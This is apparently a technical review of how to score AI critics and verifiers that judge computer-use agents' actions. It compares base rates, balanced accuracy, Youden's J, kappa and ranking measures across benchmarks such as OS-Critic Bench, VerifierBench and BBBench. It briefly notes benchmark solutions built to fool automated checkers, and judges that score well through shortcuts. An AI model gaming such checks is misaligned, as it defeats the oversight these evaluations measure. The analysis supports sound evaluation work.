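GPT-4o approved about 66% of the actions in OS-Critic Bench, GPT-5 about 49% and ScaleCUA-32B about 87%. A reader could easily see from these rates which models are biased towards approval.

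A test can also have equal numbers of correct and incorrect actions overall but unequal numbers in its parts. On the 148 web cases in OS-Critic Bench, GUI-Critic-R1 has an accuracy of 60.81%, or 90 right verdicts and 58 errors. Its F1 of 72.90% is possible only with 78 true positives, so at least 78 of the web cases are correct actions, where an equal split would have 74. HiViG's web scores raise that minimum to 81. SE-WSM-7B correctly rejected 51 web actions, so at most 97 can be correct. A judge that approves every action would therefore have an accuracy of between 53% and 66% on the web cases, or at least 55% if HiViG's scores are right.

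This does not contradict the 1:1 rule, which Wu and colleagues state for the test as a whole. A small deficit of correct actions on phones or desktops could offset a surplus on the web. HiViG's overall scores raise some doubt about the total as well. With 369 cases of each kind, a critic with an accuracy of 59.3% can't have an F1 above about 71.1%, but Lee and colleagues report 71.4%. The mistake may be in their figures, because the accuracies they give for the three platforms average 58.9%, not 59.3%. Counting the labels in the test would show whether correct and incorrect actions are equal in number, both on the web and overall.

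In the meantime, the web results should be read with some care, because GPT-5's 59.5% looks clearly better than chance if chance is 50%, but may be no better than approving every action. GPT-5's judgments of correct and incorrect actions also become less balanced on the web, where it approved 37 of at least 78 correct actions, less than half, compared with roughly three quarters on desktops. The share of correct actions also varies within *CUARewardBench*. The actions in Chrome are split evenly, 24 to 24, but those in the video player VLC are 16 correct and 10 incorrect, so approving every action scores 62% there.

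A last difficulty is that precision and its counterpart for rejections, the negative predictive value (NPV), depend on the base rate, so their values on a balanced test hold only where half of the actions are wrong. HiViG's NPV on OS-Critic Bench is 89.7%, which Lee and colleagues take as a guarantee that its interventions are highly reliable. But if 90% of an agent's actions were correct, then in 1,000 steps HiViG would reject about 17 of the 900 correct actions and about 20 of the 100 incorrect ones. Only about half of its interventions would be justified.

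The same happens to the most reliable method in *CUARewardBench*, which gives a verdict only when three judge set-ups agree. On single steps, it answers in 156 of the 346 cases, with a precision of 81.7% and an NPV of 85.1%. If 90% of the actions were good, its precision would rise to about 97% and its NPV would fall to about 41%. Most of the steps it rejected would then be good, so a system that discards rejected steps, or punishes the agent for them in training, would usually be wrong to do so.

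## The case for keeping an unequal mix and changing the score

Instead of using equal numbers, researchers can keep every labeled case, whatever the mix, and use a score that gives no credit to a judge that always gives the same answer. The main argument for this is the cost of labels. About a tenth of the steps that Wan and colleagues had people label were errors, so a balanced test made from them would throw away some 4,000 human judgments.

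In *Balanced Accuracy*, a paper mainly from Meta, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument for language-model judges in general. They agree that equal classes would be ideal, but they think test builders can rarely get them, because nobody knows the labels in advance and rare behavior, such as a violation of a safety rule, is hard to find. Dropping cases from the larger class to even the numbers wastes labels, and repeating cases from the smaller class makes the test less like the data it came from.

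A test designed to have equal numbers of correct and incorrect cases can end up with unequal numbers. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests the ability to find the first error in a solution to a mathematics problem. The researchers chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Experts then read the solutions step by step and found errors in many that had reached the right answer. In the hardest of the test's four parts, 51.8% of the solutions with right answers contained errors, so that part has 759 solutions with an error and 241 without, rather than 500 of each. To equalize all four parts, the researchers would have had to discard 1,042 of the 3,400 solutions, each of which at least three experts had checked, but they kept them all and changed the score.

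### Youden's J

Balanced accuracy is the simplest score of this kind, because it does not depend on the mix of cases. Youden's J, long in use for medical tests, contains the same information on a different scale:

*J* = TPR + TNR − 1 = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1.

A judge that always gives the same answer has a *J* of 0, and a perfect judge has a *J* of 1. A judge with a negative *J* would do better with all its answers reversed.

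Collot and colleagues give a further reason to use *J*. Suppose that researchers want to know how often a model breaks a safety rule, and let a judge do the counting. Violations are then the positive class. If their true share is *x*, the judge should report, by the same formula that Jain and colleagues used in their correction,

*y* = TPR × *x* + (1 − TNR) × (1 − *x*).

Now take two models whose true shares differ by Δ*x*. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

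Δ*y* = (TPR + TNR − 1) × Δ*x* = *J* × Δ*x*.

So the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by *J*. If *J* is 0.6, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 6 points. A constant judge has a *J* of 0, so it measures no gap. The same holds for an action critic that estimates how often two agents err. The derivation assumes that the judge's two rates are the same for both models, which is false if, for instance, the judge favors the output of its own model family.

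The paper's main example has two judges and 1,000 responses, of which 83 (8.3%) are violations. The last column of this table adds a judge that never reports a violation, for comparison.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Never reports a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of 83 | 63 | 47 | 0 |
| False alarms, of 917 | 133 | 69 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 84.7% | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| F1 | 45.2% | 47.2% | 0% |
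| Balanced accuracy | 80.7% | 74.6% | 50% |
| *J* | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0 |

Accuracy and F1 are both higher for B than for A, and accuracy is higher still for the judge that never reports anything. Balanced accuracy is higher for A, which Collot and colleagues consider the correct choice. If one model breaks the rule in 5% of its responses and another in 10%, A preserves more of the difference, reporting 17.6% and 20.6%, while B reports 10.0% and 12.4%.

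However, this argument leaves out sampling error. A's many false alarms make its figures noisier as well as higher. With 1,000 responses from each of the two models, A and B would each rank the models correctly about 96% of the time, because A's greater noise offsets its wider gap.

The paper's other example has 1,000 responses, of which 200 are violations. One judge catches 50 violations and raises 20 false alarms, and the other catches 40 and raises none. Balanced accuracy slightly favors the first judge (61% against 60%), and the paper again treats this as the right answer. But for the same pair of models, with violation rates of 5% and 10% and 1,000 responses each, the first judge would rank them correctly about 90% of the time and the second about 97%. The first judge's flag rates differ more between the two models, but the noise from its false alarms outweighs that advantage. A higher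 *J* therefore doesn't guarantee a better judge, even for comparing models, which is the purpose Collot and colleagues have in mind.

### How often each measure picks the best judge

The paper also tests the measures in a simulation of 100,000 scenarios. Each scenario has five models, with violation rates between 1% and 50%, and three judges, with rates drawn at random between 0 and 1. The best judge is the one whose reports put the most pairs of models in the right order. The simulation also tests each judge on labeled cases and, for each measure, selects the judge with the highest score. Choosing at random would select the best judge a third of the time.

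| Measure | Picks the best judge | Average loss in correctly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro-F1 (average of the F1 scores for the two classes) | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

Balanced accuracy does best, and its advantage grows as the mix of labeled cases becomes more unequal. When the share of violations falls from 30–70% to below 5%, the loss from using accuracy more than doubles, while the loss from using balanced accuracy hardly changes. Collot and colleagues found that beyond 1,000 to 2,000 labeled cases, the choice of measure matters more than additional labels.

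The percentages deserve less weight. The paper reports the same result with 800 labeled cases in one place and 2,000 in another. More importantly, the program draws the two rates independently, so half of the simulated judges are worse than chance, and nobody would shortlist those. The simulation is good evidence that balanced accuracy is the safest of these four measures when little is known about the judges, but it's a poor guide to choosing between two decent judges.

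### The harmonic mean of the two rates

Balanced accuracy lets a high rate make up for a low one. A critic with a TPR of 98% and a TNR of 32% scores 65%, the same as a critic with 65% for both. Zheng and colleagues wanted a score that would mark down both excessive criticism and the inability to find errors, so they used the harmonic mean. For a critic that approves or rejects, this is

*H* = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR).

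It equals balanced accuracy when the two rates are equal and falls further below it as they move apart. The lenient critic above gets 48%. Any constant judge gets 0, because one of its rates is 0.

*ProcessBench* is slightly stricter than this formula suggests, since a critic gets credit for a faulty solution only if it also finds the step with the first error. The paper calls its score F1, which is easy to confuse with the ordinary F1 computed from precision and recall. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses that name for results on *ProcessBench*.

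Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, call the same measure "Balanced F1" to avoid the confusion, and also report balanced accuracy. Their test has 1,860 steps from solutions that three leading models of 2025 wrote to olympiad-level problems. Experts spent more than 500 hours labeling the steps, 1,080 as correct and 780 as incorrect. Because the paper gives both averages, a reader can calculate the two rates and assume the higher one is the TPR, since the weaker models in this test approve almost everything.

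| Judge of single steps | Balanced accuracy | Harmonic mean | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 60.4% | 97.5% | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.9% | 62.3% | 90.3% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 24.7% | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always yes | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 scores higher than DeepSeek-R1 on balanced accuracy but lower on the harmonic mean. GPT-4.1 misses six out of seven incorrect steps, and the harmonic mean makes this failure obvious, while balanced accuracy makes the model look mediocre rather than poor.

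The last two rows reveal a flaw in the harmonic mean, though. It so heavily penalizes favoring one answer that adding noise can raise the score. A coin toss and a constant yes are equally uninformative about the steps, yet the coin scores 50% and the constant yes scores 0. The coin also scores twice as high as GPT-4.1, which does distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones a little. Rejecting a random half of the steps GPT-4.1 approves would raise its harmonic mean from 25% to about 53%, while lowering its *J* from 0.12 to 0.06.

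### Cohen's kappa

Another common choice is Cohen's kappa, which compares a judge's agreement with the labels to the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*p*o − *p*e) / (1 − *p*e).

Here *p*o is the share of verdicts that match the labels. The chance term *p*e is the share that would match if the judge approved the same number of cases at random. If *v* is the share of cases the judge approves and *p* is the base rate, then *p*e = *vp* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *p*). The critic in the earlier 20-case example is right on 75% of cases and approves 70% of them, so *p*e is 0.60 and κ is 0.375, close to its *J* of 0.40.

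A judge that always says yes has *v* = 1, so *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ both equal *p*, and κ is 0. On a balanced test, *p*ₑ is always 0.5 and κ equals *J*, but the two scores can differ widely on an unequal test because κ depends on the base rate.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, scored WebJudge (here with the model o4-mini) on two sets of attempts by the same web agent. Its *J* was slightly higher on the second set than on the first (0.48 against 0.45), but its κ was much lower (0.26 against 0.44). The published accuracies imply that about 55% of the attempts in the first set succeeded, and only about 15% in the second. Most of the drop in κ came from this difference in the mix, but anyone who compared only the κ values would conclude that the judge had become much worse.

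Collot and colleagues reject κ for this reason. They add that it measures the consistency of two raters, which is irrelevant when the right answer is known. This second objection seems too strong for judgments about agents, where the labels are often disputable. Rosset and colleagues, for example, use κ to compare their own judge with people. κ is 0.58 between the judge and the human labels on the second set, and 0.53 to 0.57 between two people. Neither person is the standard for the other, so κ suits this comparison better than *J* does. The base rate is also the same on both sides, so the main objection to κ does not apply.

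Precision corrects for an unequal mix less well than κ does. Rosset and colleagues cite an earlier test with 1,302 expert-labeled attempts at web tasks, on which no language-model judge had a precision above 70%. A precision of 70% would be poor if two thirds of the attempts succeeded, since a judge that always answered yes would reach 67%, but it would be good if only one third did.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, November 2026) uses κ with one change. It studies verifiers, which in this paper are programs that an agent writes to check whether an attempt at a task succeeded. Some verifiers crash or never get written, and the paper's measure, κ*, counts each missing verdict as wrong.

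The choice between κ and κ* matters a great deal. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agent program pi had the highest κ of any program (0.67) on the cases its verifiers judged. But its verifiers gave no verdict on 67 of the 189 cases, and its κ* was only 0.05. Action critics also sometimes return unusable answers, and a score that leaves these out could favor a critic that fails on the hard cases.

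With the same underlying model, GLM-5.2, seven general-purpose agent programs had κ* values from 0.16 to 0.73 on customer-service tasks. Veritas, the researchers' own system, reached 0.79. On Terminal-Bench, its κ* was 0.47. Its verifiers there accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, so they err mainly by being too strict, which κ* alone does not show.

### A test that scores constant answers at zero

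The largest recent test to keep an unequal mix is VerifierBench, from October 2026, which also covers programs that agents write to check solutions. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, collected 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid solutions to 222 tasks. The valid ones include unusual but permitted ways of doing a task, and the invalid ones include deliberate attempts to fool the checker. The score is

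TPR + TNR − 100,

with both rates in percent and averaged over tasks. This is *J* times 100, so a constant answer scores 0 and perfect judgment scores 100. As in *Veritas*, a missing verdict earns nothing. (The builders also checked that trivial verifiers, such as one that accepts everything, fail on each task's cases.)

The 19 models score from 10.6 to 62.1, with GPT-6 Astra highest, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 (54.0) and Kimi K3 (53.4). All 19 reject invalid solutions more reliably than they accept valid ones, with true negative rates of 79% to 96% and true positive rates of 21% to 70%. Most action critics are too lenient instead, so a score that penalized only leniency would miss this bias.

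Plain accuracy would have hidden much of the problem, because a program that rejects everything is right on 68.6% of the cases. The weakest model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini, would have an accuracy of about 68%, no better than that. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash would be level at about 74%, although their scores are 22.8 and 40.5. (These accuracies are approximate, because the published rates are averages over tasks.)

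The share of attacks that a verifier lets through would be just as misleading by itself, because a verifier that rejects everything lets no attacks through. On tasks that involve changes to software, 17 of the 19 models let through 0.0% of the attacks, yet their scores on those tasks range from −25.9 to 76.9.

Such verifiers are common. In records for nine of the models, programs that rejected every solution to their task, valid or not, accounted for 88% to 96% of all false rejections. In a separate batch of programs by GPT-6 Astra, about a third rejected everything. One of them, for a banking task, rejected all nine valid solutions because they used a harmless query that was missing from its list of permitted operations.

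This makes the average score harder to interpret. If the average is about 60 and a third of a model's verifiers score 0, the others must average about 90. The practical advice is then to find and discard the useless third, though the average alone might suggest that all the verifiers are moderately reliable. Yin and colleagues recommend testing whether a verifier accepts at least one correct solution, and then whether it accepts other permitted ones.

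### The weight of each kind of error

Balanced accuracy gives the two classes equal weight, which implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. In the example with 83 violations, A catches 16 more violations than B and raises 64 more false alarms, so A is the better choice if missing a violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. Accuracy counts the two errors equally, and B scores higher. Balanced accuracy counts a missed violation 11 times as much as a false alarm, because there are 11 times as many harmless responses as violations, and A scores higher. If violations made up 1% of responses, a missed violation would count 99 times as much.

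For an agent that gets 90% of its steps right, balanced accuracy counts one missed error as heavily as nine needless rejections. This ratio depends only on how rare errors are, not on how much harm they do. It may be about right when the error deletes a file, but it is far too high when the error only opens the wrong menu.

In *OSReward*, the weighting favors leniency. The full set has 1,019 attempts, 43% of them successful, and the set of hard cases has 86 successes and 198 failures. The paper reports both rates and balanced accuracy. On the hard cases, balanced accuracy separates Claude Opus 4.8 (69.7%) from a judge that always answers "failed" (50%), but plain accuracy could not.

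But on the same hard cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 68.1% in balanced accuracy and GPT-5.5 scores 67.0%, even though Sonnet accepts 108 of the 198 failures and GPT-5.5 accepts only 64. Sonnet scores higher because it also accepts 21 more successes, and each success counts 2.3 times as much as a failure. The harmonic mean reverses the order, with 67.0% for GPT-5.5 and 60.6% for Sonnet. GPT-5.5 looks like the better judge for training an agent, where false successes are the main worry. The difference in balanced accuracy is also well within the margin of error for 284 cases.

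Any single score requires a choice about how to weigh the two kinds of error. Collot and colleagues argue against reporting TPR and TNR as a pair because one judge may have the higher TPR and another the higher TNR, leaving no clear winner. But there may be no winner in that case until someone says how serious each kind of error is. In their list of limitations, they also recommend looking at the error rates for each class alongside balanced accuracy.

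### What equal numbers still buy

Changing the score removes the constant judge's advantage, but it can't supply information about a class with few cases. The standard error of balanced accuracy, roughly the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is

½ × √( TPR × (1 − TPR)/*P* + TNR × (1 − TNR)/*N* ),

where *P* and *N* are the numbers of positive and negative cases. With few positive cases, the first term dominates, however many negative cases there are. Judge A's rates, 75.9% and 85.5%, give these results:

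| Test | Positive cases | Negative cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 cases at 8.3% | 83 | 917 | 2.4 points |
| The same test after discarding surplus negatives | 83 | 83 | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 cases in equal numbers | 500 | 500 | 1.2 points |
| Random sample large enough for 500 positives | 500 | about 5,500 | 1.0 point |

Collot and colleagues are right that discarding labeled cases is wasteful. Discarding 834 of the 1,000 cases raises the standard error from 2.4 to 3.0 points and has no benefit that balanced accuracy lacks. The increase is surprisingly small for so many discarded cases, because most of their labels added very little precision.

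With the same number of labels, a test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect cases has half the standard error of a test with 8.3% violations. The unequal test would need about 3,800 cases to match 1,000 balanced ones. Whether balancing saves any work depends on how the builders find the rare cases. If they have to label a random sample of about 6,000 to get 500 violations, they have already done the labeling and should keep all the cases. If they can find more of the rare class before labeling, as Wu and colleagues may have done through their choice of agent, a balanced test takes much less labeling.

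A's balanced accuracy is 6.1 points higher than B's. If the two judges make their mistakes independently, the standard error of that difference is about 3.7 points on 1,000 cases with 83 violations, so B could still be the better judge by this measure. On 1,000 cases split equally between correct and incorrect, the standard error would be about 1.8 points, and A's lead would be clear.

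## The case for ranking candidate actions

In a yes-or-no test, the critic judges one action at a time. A ranking test measures whether the critic prefers the better actions among several possible ones for the same screen. The argument for ranking is that only the order of a critic's scores matters when it chooses among an agent's proposals.

Suppose an agent proposes one correct and one incorrect action, and two critics approve anything they score above 50%. Critic A gives the correct action 60% and the incorrect one 90%, while Critic B gives them 40% and 30%. A approves both and B rejects both, so each has an accuracy of 50%. But if each critic picked the action it scored higher, B would pick the correct one and A the incorrect one. Sun and colleagues argue that existing tests cannot show this difference, because they mostly have one action per screen and a yes-or-no label.

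### Comparing two actions

In the simplest ranking test, the critic sees one correct and one incorrect action and must choose the better one. It can't approve both, and it can't exploit the base rate of correct actions because every comparison contains one of each.

If the critic judges each action separately, the tester can compare its two answers and give half a point for a tie. Approving everything then earns 50%. With yes counted as 1 and no as 0, the points for a pair are ½ + ½ × (answer for the correct action − answer for the incorrect one). Averaged over all pairs, this gives

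½ + ½ × (TPR − (1 − TNR)) = (TPR + TNR)/2,

which is balanced accuracy. So for a critic that only answers yes or no, comparing pairs adds nothing to balanced accuracy. It adds something only if the critic gives graded scores or sees the two actions side by side.

Side-by-side comparison allows a new constant answer, "the first one", which scores 100% if the correct action always comes first and 50% if the order is random. The order often affects real judges' choices. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models choose between summaries of news articles. Swapping the two summaries changed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model and the prompt layout. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 cases. The model chose the second text both times in 794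 of them and the first both times in only one.

Stronger models are less biased by the order of the options. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of choosing the first answer was within 4 percentage points of 50%, while the rates for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 were at least 5 points away from 50%. Longer lists make the problem worse. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) shuffled the options in a classification task, and Qwen3-8B changed about 5% of its answers with two options and 17% with 20. GPT-6 Luna changed 13% of its answers on average over five datasets. These experiments used texts and general questions, so the rates for clicks on a screen could differ.

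Random order removes the advantage of a constant position, but some correct answers will still depend on the order shown. For example, a judge might give the same verdict in both orders for 60% of pairs, with 90% of those verdicts correct, and pick the second action in the remaining 40%. It would score 94% if the correct action always came second, 54% if it always came first, and 74% on average in random order. Showing every pair in both orders, and counting only the pairs that the judge gets right twice, would give 54%. This doubles the number of judgments but excludes correct answers that depend on the order.

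### One correct action against four

*WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced WebPRMBench, the main test of this kind for web agents. It has 1,150 cases, each with one correct action from a successful attempt and four rejected alternatives. When the critic compares a pair of actions, the correct one can appear on either side. The test has two measures, also used in later work such as *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026). Pairwise accuracy is the share of single comparisons that the critic gets right. Best-of-five accuracy is the share of cases in which it prefers the correct action to all four alternatives.

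| Critic | Pairwise | Best of five |
|---|---|---|
| WebArbiter-7B | 89.2% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.7% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5 | 82.1% | 65.5% |
| Web-Shepherd-8B | 64.3% | 43.3% |
| Random order | 50% | 20% |

WebArbiter-7B is the researchers' own critic, and the others date from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o-mini is slightly ahead of GPT-5 on pairs but almost 9 points behind on best-of-five accuracy, the stricter measure. If GPT-5's mistakes fell on pairs independently, its best-of-five accuracy would be about 0.82⁴, or 45%. It is 65.5% because the mistakes are concentrated in the same cases. GPT-4o-mini makes a similar number of mistakes across more cases, and a single mistake can be enough to make a system run the wrong action.

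WebArbiter's lead over GPT-5 in best-of-five accuracy shrinks from 9 points to 3 when the part of the test drawn from the dataset Mind2Web is excluded. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (2026) points out that this part overlaps with the data used to train critics like WebArbiter.

### When both actions are useless

Wu and colleagues considered pairwise comparison for OS-Oracle and rejected it. A pairwise critic has to prefer one of two actions even if neither does anything useful, so they trained theirs to judge each action alone. For example, if an agent that should rename a file proposes "Delete" and "Share", a preference for "Share" doesn't show whether the agent should click it.

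A similar problem arises when two candidate actions are both good. *Web-Shepherd* (2025), which introduced an earlier five-action test, notes that typing "Sony Camera" into a search box and clicking on the box first can both be valid. Zhang and colleagues filtered out alternatives that might work and always included a correct action. This makes their labels more reliable, but an agent's own proposals may include several correct actions or none.

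Allowing "equal" as an answer helps somewhat. Combined with instructions to judge each criterion separately, it cut the disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65% in Zarei and colleagues' experiment. But "equal" doesn't distinguish two good actions from two bad ones.

The objection is to forced choice, not to ranking itself. A critic can score each action separately, and the tester can then compare the scores. This also removes any effect of the order in which the actions are presented.

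### BBBench

Sun and colleagues took this approach in BBBench, published in May 2026. It has 18,192 labeled actions on 591 phone screens, or about 31 per screen. The screens come from 102 tasks in more than 50 Android apps. They started from a dataset that lists several valid actions for each step, then added the other tappable elements and plausible mistakes proposed by a model.

Annotators first decided whether each action advanced the task. They then divided the useful actions by efficiency and the useless ones by relevance to the request.

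| Level | Meaning | Actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | advances the task efficiently | 1,612 | 8.9% |
| Suboptimal | advances it with unnecessary steps | 652 | 3.6% |
| Semantic distractor | looks related but makes no progress | 2,871 | 15.8% |
| Unrelated error | has no connection to the task | 13,057 | 71.8% |

Three people labeled each action and the majority decided. When they disagreed, the team ran the action in a phone emulator to see whether it made progress, and a senior annotator made the final decision.

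Only 12.4% of the actions advance the task, so plain accuracy would favor a critic that rejected everything. BBBench scores the order instead.

### The two measures on five actions

Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) is higher when a critic ranks good actions near the top. An optimal action is worth 7, a suboptimal one 3, a distractor 1 and an unrelated error 0. NDCG divides each value by log₂(rank + 1), adds the results, and divides that sum by the sum for a perfect order.

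Take the screen for buying a black sweater, with a fifth action added:

| Action | Level | Value | Critic's score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add to Cart | Suboptimal | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Buy Now | Optimal | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Back | Unrelated | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Cart icon | Distractor | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Home | Unrelated | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The critic's total is 3/1 + 7/1.585 + 0 + 1/2.322 + 0 = 7.85. A perfect order gives 7/1 + 3/1.585 + 1/2 = 9.39, so the NDCG is 7.85/9.39, or 83.5%. Almost all of the loss comes from ranking "Add to Cart" above "Buy Now". If those two were swapped, the NDCG would be 99.3%, even with "Back" still ahead of the cart icon.

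Pairwise preference accuracy compares actions from neighboring levels on the same screen. Here the critic scores 0% for optimal over suboptimal, 100% for suboptimal over distractor, and 50% for distractor over unrelated. The last score is 50% because the critic ranks the cart icon above "Home" but below "Back".

A critic that gives every action the same score gets 50% on all three comparisons, because BBBench awards half a point for a tie. Sun and colleagues do not state a tie rule for NDCG. On this screen, a constant score earns 69% on average if the program breaks ties at random. If the program keeps the original order, a constant score earns 100% when the list runs from best to worst and 48% when it runs from worst to best.

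A typical BBBench screen has about 3 optimal actions, 1 suboptimal action, 5 distractors and 22 unrelated errors. Ranking these actions at random scores about 49% when NDCG covers the whole list and 21% when it covers only the top eight. An NDCG of 60% is therefore only about 11 points better than random on the whole list, and about 39 points better on the top eight.

### Critics that rank below their own base model

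Sun and colleagues tested general models, agent models and critics, including two sizes of their own BBCritic. The last three columns give the share of pairs that each model ranked in the right order.

| Model | NDCG, top 8 | NDCG, all | Optimal over suboptimal | Suboptimal over distractor | Distractor over unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 84.5% | 77.4% | 59.8% | 75.0% |
| BBCritic-7B | 75.1% | 83.2% | 78.7% | 52.7% | 74.1% |
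| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 80.7% | 80.3% | 48.0% | 69.6% |
| BBCritic-3B | 70.5% | 80.6% | 81.0% | 51.2% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.0% | 77.8% | 74.3% | 46.9% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.9% | 72.6% | 80.7% | 62.5% | 71.4% |
| GAIA | 46.2% | 63.5% | 77.2% | 45.7% | 55.3% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 6.4% | 38.5% | 26.5% | 47.6% | 37.0% |
| Constant score, random ties | about 21% | about 49% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

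GAIA and GUI-Critic-R1 were both trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on yes-or-no labels, and both have a lower NDCG than the original model. GUI-Critic-R1 does worse in every column than giving every action the same score. Reversing its ranking would raise how often it places the optimal action above a suboptimal one from 26.5% to 73.5%.

The researchers blame yes-or-no training, which lowers the scores of all wrong actions equally, whether they are near misses or absurd. BBCritic instead learns to score the recorded action above the other actions on the same screen. An experiment with identical data supports this explanation. A critic with yes-or-no training picked the right action on 54.4% of steps when each example had 2 wrong actions, but on only 50.8% when each had 16. With BBCritic's method, the share rose from 65.6% to 66.4%.

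However, some of the gap in the table may come from how the researchers turned yes-or-no critics into rankers. They used the model's raw score for the word "Correct", without comparing it with the score for "Wrong". In one of their examples, a user wants to subscribe to OpenAI's YouTube channel. GAIA approves two clicks on "Subscribe" and rejects the other nine listed actions. Ranked by raw score, though, the two clicks come seventh and eighth, and an action that opens an app without naming one comes first. Ranking by GAIA's verdicts would have put "Subscribe" at the top. One example cannot show how common this is, but the low results for GAIA and GUI-Critic-R1 are weak evidence about their judgment until someone repeats the test with a better way of turning verdicts into rankings.

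### The boundary that matters most

The hardest comparison in BBBench is between actions that are valid but inefficient and actions that are plausible but wrong. Most models score close to 50%, including the two BBCritic models, at 51.2% and 52.7%. The test has only 652 suboptimal actions, so the smaller BBCritic's result is indistinguishable from guessing. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 do better, at about 60%.

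This contradicts the paper's claim that BBCritic resolves the confusion between the two kinds. The full results don't show the intended pattern, although the YouTube example does, with scores of about 7.5 for suboptimal actions and 6.8 to 7.4 for distractors. The reason is probably that the training data counts every alternative to the recorded action as wrong. BBCritic has no direct way to learn from such labels that "Add to Cart" is better than the cart icon.

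A critic that cannot tell which actions advance the task may still be good at picking the optimal action from a list, but it will be unreliable when the list contains no optimal action.

### Does better ranking lead to better picks?

On AndroidWorld, a set of live phone tasks, an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL succeeded on 25.5% without a critic. The critics' gains follow their BBBench scores only loosely:

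| Critic | NDCG, all | How the system used it | Gain on AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBCritic-7B | 83.2% | ranking | +4.7 points |
| BBCritic-3B | 80.6% | ranking | +4.3 points |
| GAIA | 63.5% | ranking | +1.3 points |
| GAIA | 63.5% | accept or reject | +1.7 points |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 38.5% | accept or reject | +3.9 points |

GUI-Critic-R1 has by far the lowest NDCG but helps almost as much as BBCritic-3B. The difference is 0.4 points, less than one of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks. The system only used GUI-Critic-R1 to accept or reject actions, so a low ranking score is a poor reason to dismiss a critic for uses other than ranking, though ranking ability may still matter when a critic ranks actions. Only GAIA was tried both ways, and it did slightly better with accept-or-reject decisions.

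WebPRMBench has a similar exception, in which all the critics picked from five proposals. Zhang and colleagues report that on WebArena-Lite, a set of web tasks, WebArbiter-7B raised the success rate of an agent based on GPT-4o-mini from 23.5% to 40.5%. Web-Shepherd-8B added 10.9 points, and GPT-4o-mini as its own critic added only 1.0, although GPT-4o-mini scores higher than Web-Shepherd on both ranking measures. One possible reason is that the set-ups may not match exactly, because the Web-Shepherd figure comes from an earlier paper. Another is that an agent's own proposals include the doubtful actions that the builders of WebPRMBench filtered out.

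### Blocking a single action

A user deciding whether to let an agent click "Delete" has only one action and nothing to rank it against. The decision needs a threshold score below which the system blocks the action, and a critic that ranks actions well may still have no usable threshold.

Suppose a critic scores the correct action 8 and the wrong one 6 on one screen, and 5 and 3 on another. It ranks both pairs correctly, so its NDCG and pairwise accuracy are 100%. Yet any threshold that accepts the correct action with a score of 5 also accepts the wrong action with a score of 6. BBBench cannot detect this because it compares actions only within a screen, so adding 10 to every score on one screen would change neither measure.

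Setting a threshold takes labeled correct and incorrect cases. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) compared critics of mathematical reasoning, three of which gave each step a score rather than a verdict. Before testing how well these three found errors, the researchers had to choose a cutoff that maximized F1 on one labeled part of *ProcessBench*. A critic that blocks actions should therefore be evaluated on its verdicts at the threshold it will use. Sun and colleagues tested BBCritic only on picking among candidates, so their results do not show how often it would stop a bad click.

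## Do equal totals remove shortcuts?

When a test has equal numbers of correct and incorrect cases, a judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%. A judge can still score well by using a shortcut, a rule that ignores whether the action suits the task and the screen. For example, it might approve every click and reject every typed entry.

### A judge that sees only the action type

Take an invented test of 100 cases, 50 correct and 50 incorrect. "Terminate" is the action with which an agent declares the task finished.

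| Action type | Correct | Incorrect | Commoner label | Right verdicts from always giving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 36 | 24 | correct | 36 |
| Swipe | 12 | 8 | correct | 12 |
| Type | 1 | 9 | incorrect | 9 |
| Terminate | 1 | 9 | incorrect | 9 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | | 66 |

A judge that approves clicks and swipes and rejects everything else scores 66% without seeing the screenshot or the instruction. Its TPR is 96% and its TNR is 36%, so a reader would probably take it for a lenient but genuine critic. Its balanced accuracy is also 66% and its *J* is 0.32, so switching to either metric wouldn't reveal the shortcut. Only four of the 13 models that Wu and colleagues tested on OS-Critic Bench scored above 66%.

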